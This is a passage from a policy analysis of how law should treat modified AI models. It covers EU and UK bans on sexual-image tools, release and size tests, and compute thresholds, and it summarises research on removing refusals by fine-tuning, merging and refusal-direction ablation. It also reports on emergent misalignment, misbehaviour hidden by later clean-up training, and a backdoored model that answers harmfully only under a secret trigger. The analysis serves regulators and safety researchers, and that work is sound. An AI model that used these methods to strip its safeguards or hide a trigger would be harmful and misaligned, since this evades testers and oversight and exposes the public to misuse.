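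The objection is even stronger for severe misuse, because nobody advertises a model for making pathogens. A modifier can remove a model's refusals and release it "for research", and a stranger can then download it and ask for help with a weapon. A rule based on the modifier's intentions doesn't account for what the stranger intends.

Lawmakers can still list purposes they won't accept. They don't need to say what a general-purpose model is for, only to ask whether someone built or adapted it for a listed purpose. The EU and the UK have both done this for sexual images.

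### Bans on named purposes

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and on the day the ban took effect the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

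The ban covers a provider in two cases. The first depends only on purpose and applies if the system is intended to produce the banned material. The second applies if the system's design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Capability alone is not enough in either case. A modifier can easily avoid the first case by calling its product a general image generator, but the second doesn't depend on how the product is described. A firm that strips the safeguards from an image model and sells the result as "unrestricted" would still have to explain why it had nothing in place to prevent the foreseeable output.

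The wording of the second case leaves open whether developers who publish weights are responsible when someone else removes a model's safeguards. Suppose a developer trains an image model to refuse such requests, and a stranger undoes the training with a short run. If that run is a significant technical modification, the developer can say that the model was safe when released. If it isn't, the developer may have put a prohibited system on the market. A regulator who judged significance by compute would then hold the original developer responsible for the modifications that used the least compute, whereas under the one-third test low compute only excuses the modifier. There is some logic to this, because a safeguard that a trivial run can remove was a poor one, but it could be a very demanding standard for open-weight developers. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment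 until 8 January 2027.

In its note *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the Irish law firm William Fry says a provider should be able to produce an assessment of whether banned output is foreseeable, evidence of safeguards and of tests on them, and a process for handling reports of misuse. It doubts that contractual terms alone would be enough. The second case therefore requires much the same evidence as a safeguard test, but for a single harm, which makes the test much easier to design.

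The ban prohibits putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Under the AI Act, a product reaches the market only in the course of a commercial activity, even if the product is free, so a hobbyist who shares a modified model may fall outside the part that applies to providers. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users, so individual conduct is mostly left to national criminal law.

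In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. According to *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a tool is also an offence. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* describes the target as models "optimised" for creating such images. In late August 2026 the official statute site still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

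The word "adapting" can apply directly to someone who modifies a model, however little training they do and whether or not they publish anything. Prosecutors would presumably look at the training data, the outputs and what the person wrote about the model. The broad offence also creates a difficulty for safety testers, who may need to possess the tool to study it. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers will be able to permit approved organisations to hold these tools for purposes such as testing.

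Both laws work because society already considers the output unacceptable, whoever asks for it, and an investigator can recognise it. Knowledge of chemistry or software flaws is different because the same answer may help a defender or an attacker. A list of banned purposes would therefore catch the rare modifier who announces a harmful aim and few others.

### Who can get the model

Release affects how many people can misuse a model and what its provider can do about it. A firm that offers a modified model through its own website can watch for abuse, change the filters and close accounts, but someone who posts the weights can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded. A firm that lets only its own staff use the model, on its own servers, exposes few people to it, though those staff may make decisions that affect many others.

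The EU's new ban takes account of how a model is released. Recital 12 of the amending law suggests that providers who keep control through a platform or web interface could track and report misuse. Corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. This is realistic, but it means that a provider has less to do after an open release, when mistakes last longest. A regulator worried about permanent harm would ask for more testing before such a release to compensate. The AI Act's general rules instead excuse most providers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation. One reason to favour openness is that outsiders can inspect the model and find faults that its provider missed.

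Recital 97 of the Act lifts the duties on providers of general-purpose models for purely internal use, provided that the internal process isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The model also must not carry systemic risk. These conditions are hard to apply over time. A bank might fine-tune a model to sort its internal email, then let it sort customers' complaints. It hasn't supplied the model to anyone, but the model may have become essential to a service. A regulator would need the firm to keep an up-to-date list of the processes that use the model.

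Testing also makes it harder to tell when a model has been released. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Developers commonly put unreleased models on public comparison sites, send a share of their users' requests to a new version, or give selected customers a private preview. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify which of these practices count as release. Without a limit on how long a preview lasts or how many people can use it, a modifier could call a product a preview for years. The useful questions for a regulator are how many outsiders have access to the model, for how long, and whether the firm can withdraw it.

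The number of users is the most direct measure of reach. It is one factor in deciding whether a model carries systemic risk under the AI Act. Under Annex XIII, a model has a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The provider of a hosted model can count its accounts, but user counts for open-weight models are much less reliable, because one person can download a file many times or pass a single copy to thousands of others. A modifier who wanted to stay below a limit on users could also publish the same weights under several names.

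Even an accurate count of users is a poor measure of how many intend harm. Suppose a general assistant has a million users and one in 100,000 wants to misuse it, which is 10 people. A modified model advertised as having no refusals might have only 500 users, but if one in ten has a harmful aim, that is 50 people. A threshold of 10,000 users would cover the first model but not the second. User numbers are a better guide to harms that fall on ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, than to harms that a few malicious people could cause.

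### How large the modifier is

Size tests are easy to check because firms already keep accounts and payroll records. California's frontier AI law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", defined as frontier developers whose annual gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. To apply this test, the regulator needs the accounts, a list of affiliated companies and the compute figure that makes the firm a frontier developer.

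A revenue test is reasonable for original developers, because mostly rich companies build frontier models and the test spares universities and small firms. But revenue can lag behind capability. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would fall below the threshold, and so would a firm in its first year of rapid growth.

The wealth of whoever modifies a model is a poor guide to the risk of the modification. If an individual and a bank make the same change to the same weights, the resulting models are identical. The individual may well pose the greater risk, because the bank has lawyers and a reputation to lose. A revenue test would cover only the bank, and California's might not cover even the bank, since a small modification probably doesn't make it a frontier developer. Williams and colleagues wanted a criterion to track risk, be easy to measure and limit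 the number of people affected, and revenue meets only the last two of these aims well.

The EU mostly uses a developer's size to adjust duties and penalties that other criteria have triggered. Under the amended Act, providers of high-risk systems can scale their quality management to their size, and smaller firms can use a simplified documentation form. They must still achieve the level of protection the Act requires. The relief covers small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) and, in part, "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750 staff).

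Size also changes the maximum fine, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. Large firms face the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, and small firms face the lower. Small mid-caps get the lower figure for breaking the rule on marking AI-generated content, but not for breaking the ban on sexual images. For three imaginary firms, the maximum fines would be:

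| Firm | Annual turnover | Breaking the image ban | Breaking the marking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise | €10 million | €0.7 million | €0.3 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €3 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million |

The small mid-cap could be fined up to 35% of a year's turnover for breaking the ban, and the other two up to 7%. On a literal reading, the maximum fine for a start-up with no turnover is zero, because its cap is the lower of two figures and 7% of zero is zero. National authorities can still order it to withdraw the product, but a fine would not deter a new company set up to sell a single modified model.

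The obvious way for a large firm to get around a size test is to set up a small company to modify the model. A subsidiary would gain it little, because California counts the revenue of affiliates and the EU's definition of a small enterprise takes linked companies into account. An independent contractor is harder to deal with. A large firm could buy a finished modified model from a five-person company that made it at its own risk, and a test based on the modifier's size would cover only the five-person company. The regulator would also have to ask who paid for the work and who uses the result.

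## How little training weakens a model's safeguards

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much training it takes to weaken a model's safeguards. For almost every model tested, it takes a tiny fraction of the original training, and the amount hardly depends on the model's size. A compute threshold is therefore unlikely to catch modifiers who do this. A modifier can also remove refusal by editing the weights directly, without training, but the experiments described here involve training runs.

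### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chat models with extensive safety training, on small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its online service, and Meta had published the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has 7 billion parameters. They then tested the models on 330 different requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

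| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples cost less than $0.20. Most of the damage to its safeguards came from the first few examples, and going from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. The number of passes over the data also mattered little.

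Qi and colleagues counted examples rather than tokens, so estimating the share of the original compute they used requires assuming a length for each example. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. If each example had 500 tokens and the training made five passes, as in the first section's illustration, the 100-example run used one eight-millionth of the original compute and the 10-example run used one eighty-millionth. These shares are so small that the assumed length hardly matters. OpenAI has not published the figure needed to do the same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

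This is a safeguard test, so a high harmfulness rate doesn't by itself mean a dangerous model.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, and developers have had time to improve safety training since. The broadest later test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and came mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them had extra defences built in. A scoring program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

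They also required a modified model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the results would have been misleading. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they modified to be as harmful as possible fell from 59% to 18% on that test, and a model that has lost so much ability may agree to any request without being much use.

Even with the condition, all 21 models ended up above 0.74 under the most effective kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. However, the chat version of Mistral 7B already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering weakened its safeguards much less than those of a model that had refused nearly everything.

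In tests that Hossain and colleagues describe as preliminary, larger models were no harder to weaken. With only 64 examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. The researchers give the number of examples but no token count. With 500 tokens per example and five passes, 64 examples come to 160,000 tokens, or about one part in 94 million of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. The researchers tried 30 variants and reported the worst, but all 30 runs together would come to about one part in 3 million.

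The number of examples needed to remove refusal stays about the same while the developer's training data grows, so those examples make up a smaller share of that data as models improve. This is the opposite of what would make a compute threshold effective.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of open-weight models in general in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They write that malicious users can undo safety training more easily when they have the weights, and that testers still can't reliably measure how well a safeguard would stand up to a real attempt. In *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the University of Waterloo's announcement of the 21-model study, researcher Sirisha Rambhatla says the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result also suggests this, since those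 researchers never had the weights.

There is less evidence about the strongest open-weight models, because their developers seldom publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported trying to undo the safeguards by fine-tuning before release. Some other recent model may resist such fine-tuning better than the ones in the studies, but nobody has shown one that does.

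### Why refusal gives way so easily

After pre-training, developers use comparatively few examples to teach a model to refuse, and this training seems to change much less of its behaviour than one might expect.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety-trained models nearly always refuse in the same words. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When it was made to begin every answer with an apology and a refusal, that rate fell to 2.1%. The model carried on refusing because text that begins with those words usually continues that way.

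They then compared the predictions of the safety-trained and untrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mostly taught the model how to begin its reply. The likely cause is the training data. People who write example refusals have the model refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes an example in which it starts to help and then refuses.

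Fine-tuning on harmful examples therefore only has to change the opening of the model's answers. Qi and colleagues observed this in Llama-2-7b-Chat, updating its weights once after each batch of examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

If this account is right, the model already had the knowledge behind a dangerous answer, and modifying it takes very little compute because it has almost nothing new to learn. The account also suggests a remedy, which is to train models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The researchers found that this often made the safeguards more robust.

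Some of the damage may instead come from forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites part of what it learned before. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) gives this explanation, which fits the cases where the new training has nothing to do with refusal.

### Harmless data, weaker safeguards

A modifier can weaken safeguards without trying to. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on popular public collections of harmless instructions and answers, with a single pass over the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively.

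These effects are smaller than those of deliberate removal, though the runs were much larger. The first collection has roughly 50,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, one pass would be 25 million tokens, or one eighty-thousandth of Llama 2's original compute. That is about 100 times the compute of the deliberate 100-example run, but harmful answers rose only about a fifth as much. Ranking the two runs by compute therefore puts them in the wrong order of risk. The one-third test would treat them the same, since both used far less than a third of the original compute.

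*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found the same erosion with less data. Models that had refused every request on the same kind of test gave harmful answers more than half the time after training on 100 harmless examples. The researchers suspected that a few of the examples conflicted with the safety training, so they tried training on only those that conflicted with it least. This cut the rate from 83.0% to 54.2% for one model, but the rate stayed above 52% for every model. The 2023 work used different models and training methods, so the difference between 16% and 52% may be due more to the models than to the data.

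The effect also occurs with data other than chat. *Unforgotten Safety* reports it after training on mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and computer code. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found it in models that take speech and sound as input, though its severity depended on the design of the part that processes the audio. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a company offering fine-tuning can't easily prevent the effect, because a filter that detects toxic training data won't flag harmless data.

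Someone modifying a model in good faith can reduce the damage with little extra training. In the 2023 study, mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of proper refusals into the harmless data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to about 20%, still above the original 5.5%.

How serious this is depends on how much the safeguards weaken and on what the model knows. It matters little if a customer-service bot becomes slightly more willing to write a rude poem. Hossain and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model had an average score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. A regulator using a safeguard test could reasonably set its limit between those two scores.

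### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In the cases so far, a model answers requests it should refuse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes without telling the user about the holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models also began to give toxic and harmful replies to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code came with an educational reason for the security holes. The effect therefore seems to have depended less on the code itself than on what secretly writing it implied about the writer.

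*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with this fault can keep refusing plainly harmful requests while its answers to open questions about power, harm or society get worse. A safeguard test that only counts refusals could therefore pass such a model.

According to the overview in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other groups have since reproduced the effect with other training data, including bad medical advice, and in models built to reason at length. How common the effect is remains in dispute. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found a clear effect: deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points, and scores on a general alignment test worsened by 13.4. It then tested open-weight models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, training each model twice. Few showed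 a significant effect both times. Models that had behaved better before the training tended to worsen more.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models). This is compatible with the finding above, because a fall in an average score is an easier standard to meet than a significant effect in two separate runs, and two of the four were OpenAI models, where the effect has been strongest from the start. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be real, but nobody can yet predict which models will show it.

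The compute involved is small here too. For GPT-4o, it can't be expressed as a share of the original training, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of that training. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so even 10,000 examples of 500 tokens would be about one seven-millionth of that. The threat from ordinary modifiers is probably smaller than the experiments suggest, since a firm's training data rarely consists of a single kind of bad example. The *Innocuous-Seeming Data* overview cites one critic who calls training on nothing but narrow data unrealistic and recommends mixing in harmless material.

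But mixing in harmless material can hide the problem as well as reduce it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o the insecure-code training, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Afterwards it misbehaved only 0.1% of the time on the standard questions and recovered its accuracy on a test of truthfulness. When the questions resembled the original coding data, some of the bad behaviour came back, though rarely. Someone who cleaned up a model this way would believe it was fixed, and an ordinary test would support that belief.

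A modifier can also do this on purpose. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the standard requests, not far above the original model, but to 63.3% of them under a condition known only to the modifier. This is a problem for every trigger that relies on testing, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a compute trigger, because hiding the change also took little compute.

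### Training that resists tampering

This could change if developers made safeguards hard to remove, which for an open-weight model means building them into the weights before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim of this work as making removal require something closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. If a developer achieved that, the one-third test would work well for safeguards almost by definition.

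Current methods fall far short of preventing tampering. Most add a final stage of training in which the developer simulates attempts to undo the safeguards and trains the model to resist them. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four of the seven left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two chat models they were compared on. One lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on a single model and did not help on the other two. Two defences badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their scores on the knowledge test from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and tampering still worked on the damaged models.

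The defences did better against weak attacks. With careful tuning, one defence held a deliberately weak attack on the Qwen model to 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. A full-strength attack still reached at least 0.82 on every model, whatever the tuning. Such a defence might stop someone who follows the first recipe they find, but it wouldn't stop anyone persistent.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training updates, while outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. At about 30,000 tokens per update, roughly the rate in the filtering experiment described next, 500 updates would use 15 million tokens. That is about 0.003% of the training tokens for a model trained on 550 billion.

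Unlearning, a related approach, is meant to train dangerous knowledge out of a finished model. The *Frontier Open-Weight* framework reports that researchers have undone some of the best versions by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to that knowledge. Unrelated examples could restore the knowledge because the method had hidden it instead of removing it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

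The strongest result so far comes from leaving the dangerous material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they first removed documents on biology that could bear on weapons. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, and the filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subject.

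The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text they had filtered out, over 10,000 updates. The models still resisted substantially, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after training had withstood. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models but quickly broke the other defences.

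This is one of the few experiments with a token count, so the conversion needs no guesswork. Dividing 305 million by 550 billion gives 0.055% of the original compute, or about one part in 1,800. That share is over 4,000 times that of the 100-example run that removed most of Llama 2's refusals.

Each attempt is also still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is about $70 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes the same criticism of the whole field, that even thousands of updates may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. The researchers stopped at 305 million tokens, so nobody knows where the defence would have failed. Bengio and colleagues say that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, but their figure seems to rest on this same study,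 so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, though a person who already has the documents has less need of the model. None of the defences held when the testers supplied the information and also trained the model further. Bengio and colleagues add that developers find it hard to filter very large multilingual datasets without mistakes, and that filtering may remove some beneficial abilities. They also say it seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow type of behaviour. The test models were small and not built to compete with commercial ones.

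For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that somebody would attack the safeguards and tested how capable the resulting model could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Removing the safeguards therefore matters less, as long as o3 remains a sensible standard for comparison, but it is no harder to do.

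### Where a compute limit would have to sit

If developers started releasing filtered models, relearning the missing subject would take real training, so compute would be some evidence of whether a modifier had done it. But a limit at one third of the original training compute would be far too high. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, it would allow 183 billion tokens of further training, about 600 times the most that the defence has been shown to withstand. A useful limit would have to come from tests on each model, as Williams and colleagues suggest with their published "buffers", and it might be well under a tenth of one percent.

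It would also cover only the subject that the developer had filtered out. A model can contain no information about viruses but a great deal about fraud, and if its refusals on fraud come from ordinary safety training, a modifier can remove them with 100 examples. The limit for biology would be thousands of times too high for fraud, so a regulator who set one limit for the whole model would have the same problem as with the one-third test.

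Filtering also does not protect models that have already been released. If tampering with a new model takes too much compute, a modifier can start from an older one that takes less.

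## Merging, refusal-direction ablation and weight editing

Some people modify models without training them. They average the weights of two finished models, suppress the internal signal behind refusal, or overwrite the few weights that hold a particular fact. These changes take so little computation that a rule based on training compute must either ignore them or attribute to the modifier the compute that others used to train the original models.

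### Averaging two models

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair of matching weights:

w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂

Here w₁ is a weight in one parent model, w₂ is the weight in the same position in the other, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first parent contributes. If w₁ is 0.50, w₂ is 0.40 and a is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.45. The computer repeats this for every position, so both parents need the same architecture.

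Averaging the weights of two models trained separately from scratch seldom works well, because the same skill may be stored in different parts of each. Most merges therefore combine fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and versions with the same starting point can often be blended with little loss. If one version has learned some law and the other some French, the average keeps part of what each learned.

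Averaging keeps only part of each version's change. Suppose the weight in the example was 0.40 in the base model and only the first version changed it. The average then keeps half of that change. Another method, task arithmetic, adds each version's whole change to the base model, which gives 0.50.

Hobbyists and firms have plenty of fine-tuned versions to choose from, so it matters what they gain by merging them. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections with six methods and scored the results on 16 standard tests. Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains:

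| Versions combined by task arithmetic | Share that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.1 points |
| 2 | 49% | about 0 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.5 points |
| 6 | 100% | +0.7 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.0 points |

The base models averaged 55.3%, so one point is a small improvement, but it took almost no compute and came from merging versions that were mostly worse than the base model. For three of the four models, merges of at least four versions beat the best single version on average.

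An average over 16 tests can hide larger changes on individual tests. The biggest gain was about 13%, on physical reasoning, when another of the six methods combined all twelve versions of the smallest Llama model. The same method lowered that model's average score by 2.5 points. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would care more about the 13% than about the average, but none of the 16 tests was designed to measure dangerous skills.

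All six methods used almost no compute compared with training, but their results differed considerably. The two that moved the weights furthest from the base model lost 2.4 and 5.4 points on average when they combined twelve versions. Distance moved was therefore a better guide than compute to how much damage a merge had done. Hitit and colleagues didn't test whether distance could also indicate a new danger.

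### How a merge changes safety

A merged model inherits some of each parent's behaviour, including its tendency to refuse. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their pre-trained versions, which had not been through safety training. Merging changed the models' propensities but had little effect on their hazardous knowledge. As the pre-trained version's share rose, scores fell on ToxiGen, a test of how readily a model produces toxic text, and levelled off at about the pre-trained versions' own scores, between 43% and 60%. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62% throughout.

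The paper argues that such merges add no new risk to the public because anyone can already download the pre-trained version. That is a fair point where the developer has published that version, but some developers release only the finished chat model. The paper also claims that any such merge is at least as safe as the pre-trained version, but two tests can't establish that. A pre-trained model tends to continue a text instead of following instructions, so it makes a clumsy assistant. A merge that follows instructions well and refuses less than the chat model could be more useful to a malicious person than either of the original models.

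Merging can also restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merged the weight changes from safety training into Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance. The resulting models were substantially safer and lost little or none of their specialist skill. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the damage to its safeguards without extra safety data.

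A well-meaning modifier can thus use little compute to repair the accidental erosion that harmless fine-tuning causes. The repair and the dilution take about the same amount of arithmetic, so measuring compute doesn't distinguish them. A rule that put heavy duties on every merge would discourage both.

### Whose compute counts in a merge

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission adds the compute used to train the merged models to the new model's cumulative total, but the one-third test counts the compute "used for the modification". Averaging two models that each took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train takes only a few operations per weight. A modifier who does this has used compute equal to either almost 0% or 100% of the original model's, depending on which passage applies.

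The plain wording favours counting almost no compute, because the modifier used only enough to average the weights, and other people had used the rest earlier for their own purposes. The case for 100% rests on the paragraph that sets the one-third test, which refers readers to the annex for the meaning of "training compute". If the compute used to train the merged weights counts, a modifier exceeds the limit whenever the second parent took more than a third as much compute as the first.

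But the merging rule is part of the cumulative count, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The narrow count for other models leaves out the second parent's training, because that training updated a different model's weights. The broad reading therefore has little support outside the systemic-risk class.

Even within that class, the broad reading counts too much compute. The annex's rule also covers models that start from existing weights, as every fine-tuned model does. If inherited compute counted as compute used for the modification, the 100-example run would include all the compute used to train its base model and come out above 100%. To avoid that, the broad reading has to count the compute behind weights brought in from elsewhere but not the compute behind the original model's weights, a distinction the Commission doesn't draw.

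Shared ancestry causes another difficulty. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model both contain the same pre-training, and the Commission doesn't say whether to count it twice. The table shows the modifier's share of the original compute if each version's fine-tuning used 1% as much compute as the base model:

| Compute attributed to the modifier | Parents trained separately, at equal cost | Two versions of one base model |
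|---|---|---|
| Only the averaging | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Everything behind the second parent | 100% | 100% |
| Only what isn't already behind the first parent | 100% | about 1% |

The last row is the most sensible form of the broad reading, because the base model was trained only once. It would leave most real merges well below the limit, since people rarely merge models that were trained separately. But someone who merged a base model with twelve fine-tuned versions of it, each made using 3% of the base model's training compute, would add 36% and become a provider, even though Hitit and colleagues' results suggest the gain might be about one point.

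The answer can also depend on which parent is the "original". If one parent took 9×10²⁵ FLOP to train and the other 2×10²⁵, the other parent's compute is 22% of the original's when the first is the original, and 450% when the second is. A modifier would naturally call the parent that took more compute the original.

Two policy reasons support counting the parent models' training compute. First, neither parent's developer can foresee what its model will become when a stranger merges it with another, and the Commission relies on the same lack of foresight when it gives modifiers duties over systemic risk. Second, ignoring the parents would create a loophole. A firm could fine-tune two copies of a model, using 20% of the original compute on each, and then average them. Each run would fall below the one-third threshold and averaging requires no training, but the two runs together would add 40%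 to the original compute.

On the other side, the duties fit a merger badly. A modifier who becomes a provider must publish a summary of the training data used in the modification, but someone who has only averaged the weights of two downloaded models has used none. The Commission also expects few modifications to meet its criterion at present, which is hard to reconcile with a reading that would make a provider of everyone who merges two versions of an advanced model. In distillation, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, so a modifier who transferred the second parent's skills that way would not have to count that parent's compute.

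One compromise is to apply the narrower rule suggested earlier for successive runs and count only the compute that the modifier, and firms it controls or hires, spent on any of the merged weights. The firm with two 20% runs would then reach 40% and become a provider, while a hobbyist who averaged two downloaded models would have used almost no compute. The phrase "used for the modification" can be read this way, though the Commission hasn't adopted that reading.

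Merges would still fall into the same gap near the systemic-risk threshold as fine-tuning does. If two separately trained parents each took 6×10²⁴ FLOP, the merged model would have a total of 1.2×10²⁵, yet nobody would have to meet the duties for systemic risk. The gap is probably more of a legal problem than a danger to the public, because the presumption is based on compute used to train one model, and averaging two models is unlikely to add as much capability as doubling the training of either.

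### Suppressing refusal

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a recurring pattern in the numbers corresponds to a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on one such direction. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but when the researchers suppressed the direction, the models refused fewer and gave some unsafe answers. Strengthening the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers reported only a small effect on the models' other abilities. Suppressing the direction is called ablation, and changing the model's weights can make the effect permanent.

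The compute involved is tiny on any plausible assumption. Suppose working out the change meant running a million tokens through the 7-billion-parameter model from the first section. At two operations per parameter per token, that would take 1.4×10¹⁶ FLOP, or one six-millionth of the compute used to train the model. A compute limit low enough to cover this modification would also cover fine-tuning the same model for five passes on more than about 130 ordinary examples of 500 tokens each.

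Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of the main findings, both from 2025: Wollschläger and colleagues reported that families of directions can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from the recognition of harm. A model's internal signal that a request is harmful can remain even when the model no longer refuses it.

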